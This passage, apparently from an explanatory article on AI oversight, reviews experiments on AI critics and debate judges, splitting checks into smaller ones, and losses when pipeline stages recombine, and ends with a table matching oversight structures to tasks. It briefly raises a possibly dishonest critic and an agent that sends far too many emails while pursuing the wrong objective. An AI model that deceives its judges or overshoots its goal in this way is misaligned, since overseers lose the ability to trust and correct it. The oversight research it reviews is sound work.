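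| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's points without checking them. Since the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both lacking in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

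In all five pairs, the debater model was better at judging solutions than at writing them, so the premise that checking is easier than producing didn't predict where critics would help. A critic needs an advantage over the judge, which the premise doesn't address. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring that advantage on the intended kind of task before relying on debate.

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of further layers with less effort, since judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw a full debate or only the opening statements. On the programming problems, a second consultant that argued for its own solution was not a substitute for the critic.

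When the critic helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have done about as well by using its verdicts directly. A separate judge is more valuable when the critic might be dishonest, but these critics were free to say what they thought. The problems also had definite answers that a judge could work out or test. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will help with tasks such as designing experiments, where a hidden confound is hard to find but easy to recognise once someone mentions it, but they haven't tested this.

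### Matching the structure to the task

Splitting a check into smaller ones has drawbacks even when the smaller checks together cover everything the original did. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks. As with the hundred page-readers, extra checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. They also leave the person less effort to spend on each check.

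Suppose each check lets a false claim pass at most half of the time, whatever happened in the earlier checks. Five checks then let through at most one false claim in 32. To accept 90% of true claims as well, the person has to get each check right about 98% of the time ($0.98^5 \approx 0.90$). Splitting is worthwhile if a fifth of the effort is enough to reach that accuracy on a small check, but the full effort isn't enough to meet both targets with one big check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc give an example in which five small random tests of a matrix multiplication meet both targets, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort doesn't. They had to assume how hard each task is for a person.

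Their guarantee also requires every check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim. If a conference schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks one, checking a random requirement has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. If nobody listed the broken requirement, no number of checks will find it. Omissions are therefore hard to catch through decomposition unless somebody reviews the list itself. They are also hard for critics, who can't quote a missing item. But a critic can still ask what the report doesn't cover, and a judge who hears "It never considers crowds walking in step" can look for the topic.

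Recombination is often the weak point of horizontal decomposition, even when the subquestions are good. In *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026), a model divided database questions into 258 subquestions, and human reviewers judged 96.9% of them valid. Some of the final queries still lost the meaning of the original question when the system combined the pieces.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy a pipeline loses when later stages can't see the original problem. In the worst case, a small open model solved 15.0% of a set of maths problems through a four-stage pipeline, 55.5% when every stage could also see the problem, and 79.5% when it answered in one go. Much of the loss came from how one stage passed on its results. In a three-stage version, telling an early stage to list the relationships between the quantities in the problem, as well as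 the quantities themselves, reduced the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. If only one later stage could see the problem, it worked best to choose the stage right after the one that dropped information. These models were solving problems rather than checking solutions. Merging book summaries also worked better when the model could consult the original text.

The table sets out what follows for a developer choosing a structure.

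| Property of the task | If the task has it | If it doesn't | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pieces can be judged independently | Split the verdicts once there are too many for one judge | Judge the whole, or judge both the whole and the pieces | Experiments on checklists, database queries and proofs |
| A flaw can be pointed to | Add a critic who is better than the judge at finding flaws | Score the work aspect by aspect | Experiments for critics; argument for scoring by aspect |
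| The typical flaw is an omission | List what the work should contain, and have a critic look for gaps in the list | Have a critic examine the finished work | Argument |
| The leaves have checkable answers | Check every step | Let checkers say they are unsure, and have critics challenge the rest | Experiments in maths and code; one fact-checking experiment on unsure answers; argument for adding critics |
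| Recombination needs judgement | Show the original task to whoever combines the pieces, and ask what the pieces have in common | Use a fixed rule, such as rejecting the work if any piece fails | Experiments for showing the task, mostly on solving problems; argument for the search for shared assumptions |

Agents that work for hours on open-ended tasks are hard to place in this table, and the September 2026 survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* considers it too early to rank oversight methods for them. The evidence for checking steps comes mainly from mathematics, where many steps have a definite answer, but an agent's steps often don't. The survey also points out that catching bad steps is no evidence that a checker would notice an agent pursuing the wrong objective. For example, an agent told to increase the number of replies to a company's emails might write each message correctly but send far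 too many.
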